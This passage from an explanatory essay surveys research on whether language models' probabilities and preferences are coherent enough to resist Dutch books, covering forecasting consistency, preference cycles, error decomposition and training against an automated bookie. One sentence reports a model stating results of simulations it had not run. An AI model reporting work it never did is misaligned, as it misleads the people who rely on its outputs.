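- Adding the remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way" increased it too.

Randomness explains little of this. The model gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging its answers helped only modestly.

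*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found a difference between asking questions in one chat and in many. The researchers asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each: the probabilities of all the possibilities should add up to 1, a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one, and an event should get the same probability when it is worded differently. When each question had its own chat, most models broke most rules in more than half the scenarios. When all the questions came in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

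So these models can apply the rules to answers they can see. A bookie who wanted to exploit them would open a new chat for each bet, much as a trader could get around the warehouse system's log by sending a different person for each loop.

Reasoning before answering also helps models learn from evidence. In a game about classifying fictional proteins, Filbry and colleagues gave models all the relevant probabilities and compared their updates with conditionalisation. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points below that of a perfect reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the perfect reasoner. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it hadn't run, but did well once it could run code.

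### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

The best-known evidence that AI systems become less exploitable comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, drawn from a set of 500. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets. The rate fell as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest ones. Larger models' choices also fit a single utility function better, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

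The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for it and found that larger models chose more consistently when the order of the options was swapped. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not report a preference gap, and a model could pick the same option every time without preferring it.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) questions whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise around one ranking. The researchers had seven open models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one ranking and adds independent noise each time it chooses, its choices should satisfy a strict condition. When it picks A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models violated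 this condition more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them on each occasion, which would make it something like the board that votes in circles. On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers, but about five were needed for DeepSeek-R1 14B's. Since violations also appeared in questions about populations and half-lives, some of them probably reflect unsettled beliefs rather than values.

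Both sets of results can be right. In the example above, a model that picks A over C only 55% of the time breaks the strict condition, but its majority choices contain no cycle. A bookie could profit from the model only by luck or over many attempts, so its inconsistency needn't guarantee anyone a profit.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that six models also priced options inconsistently. Each model was given a description of a user's tastes and asked what the user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In other sessions, it was asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. The two methods would agree on average if one set of values lay behind the answers, but they disagreed for every model. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical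 error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

After allowing for chance variation, Claude Opus 4.8's answers disagreed about which option was better in six of 48 comparisons, and GPT-5.5's did in one of 48. People show similar preference reversals with bets. Suppose a shopping assistant values room A at $30 more than room B when it prices them separately, but values B at $10 more when it compares them directly. If it used the separate prices for one trade and the direct comparison for the next, a seller could charge it $30 to swap B for A and then $10 to swap back. But Ford and colleagues didn't let anyone trade with the models, and they assumed that an option's value doesn't depend on how much money the user has left.

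Even consistent choices may not show what a model will work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions that predicted 94% of seven models' choices in held-out comparisons. They then asked each model to write essays, translations and other documents for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer chose the entry written for the outcome the model preferred 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. An instruction to try hard produced the better entry 77% of the time.

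The models did respond to some outcomes, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Writing quality is also only one kind of behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes describe models' later actions better than the models' stated preferences do. Still, the writing result makes it harder to predict that a model would resist a money pump just because its answers fit a utility function.

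### Another meaning of "incoherence"

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities are more of a "hot mess", meaning their behaviour fits a single goal less well. He asked one group to rank AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. This is evidence about people's impressions, much like Stanovich's comparison of people with other animals.

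Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance from making different mistakes on different attempts. Their "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. A model with 0.30 of squared bias and 0.10 of variance has an error-incoherence of 25%. A better model with 0.05 of each has an error-incoherence of 50%, even though its total error is a quarter as large.

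The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence.

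If these trends continue, powerful systems may fail more often through inconsistent errors than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But the results don't show that larger models are more exploitable. A model that always has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has no variance, yet anyone can make a Dutch book against it. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts were incoherent in this repeatable way. Conversely, a model might give different answers on different days but keep its credences coherent within each conversation, so nobody could exploit it within one conversation.

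### Training against a bookie

If ordinary training doesn't compare a model's answers to different wordings, developers could add a penalty that does. Dragonevskiy tried this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each training step, a program found the most profitable bets against the model's credences in a claim and its negation, or in the same claim in two formats. The model's penalty included the profit.

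The first attempt used four training runs. The new penalty almost eliminated exploitability on claims and their negations, but two of the runs ruined the model's accuracy. Some models avoided exploitation by answering 0.5 to everything, and others by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth, and both strategies made the models useless for forecasting.

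Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty for inaccurate credences and selected the best version of the model from each run. A control group learned the same facts without either penalty. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, Brier penalty and bookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability, claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Exploitability, two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
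| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The middle column is the best guide to what ordinary training does. Learning facts made the model much more accurate but no less exploitable. The increases in exploitability are small compared with the variation between runs. When Dragonevskiy used the Brier penalty without the bookie, exploitability on claims and their negations fell to 0.118, but on the two formats it was 0.137, no better than in the control group. The theory predicts this, because a scoring rule can discourage incoherence between answers it scores without ever comparing two wordings directly.

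The protection also extended somewhat beyond the training examples. The model became more coherent about chains such as "A is older than B, B is older than C", although the bookie had never bet on them. Dragonevskiy had predicted that training on pairs of statements wouldn't help with groups of three, so this part of the theory needs revision. A second model, Phi-3.5, had learned one phrase for "it is not the case that". On a new phrase with the same meaning, its exploitability rose from almost zero to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for its control group.

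Results on the 7-billion-parameter model were less stable. One of four runs again lost most of its accuracy, though a few later runs with different settings avoided this. All the claims came from templates, and Dragonevskiy hasn't tested whether the protection carries over to ordinary text. The work has a single author and hasn't been peer reviewed. Still, it suggests that developers can deliberately train a small model to avoid particular Dutch books.

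### Would a real exploiter succeed?

These experiments treat a model's stated probability as a price at which it must trade. None of them gave a model money and let someone try to take it, and Andrews and Sarkar stress that the profits they report measure incoherence and are not financial returns. The closest thing to a live opponent is a small network that Dragonevskiy trained to place bets, though the language model still could not refuse them. The network saw four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit and four that couldn't, without being told which were which, and learned to put 75% of its budget on the four that could.

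Even without becoming coherent, a model that could set its own terms might protect itself by leaving a margin between its buying and selling prices, as the agent in the horse race did. Andrews and Sarkar's profit measure equals the largest adjustment needed to make the forecasts coherent, so a margin of that size on each side of the forecasts is enough. On average, GPT-OSS-120B would need a margin of 0.2 cents on a $1 ticket, but Mistral Small 3.2 would need 20 cents and would have to turn down a lot of good bets.

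A real exploiter could also keep adding related questions, which can only increase the profit available, and try different remarks until one moved the price the way they wanted. The researchers did neither, so a low score on their fixed list of 14 questions doesn't establish that a model is safe from someone who chooses the questions.

There is even less evidence that models seek immunity without prompting. Filbry and colleagues noticed that models with reasoning switched on often kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of words or symbols longer than necessary. That shows some tendency to look for mistakes, but the models were only checking their answer to the current question. GPT-OSS-120B could give consistent answers to stock questions when it saw them all together, but when it got them one at a time, it didn't reliably work out the related probabilities needed to keep its answers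 consistent.

A better test would be to give a model a record of its past forecasts and some spare computing time, without telling it to check anything, and see whether it looks for contradictions and repairs them. If its developers had trained it against a bookie like Dragonevskiy's, the search might only be a habit that training had rewarded. The evidence for a drive in Omohundro's sense would be much stronger if the model had never been rewarded for consistency and still gave up time on its main task to look for contradictions.
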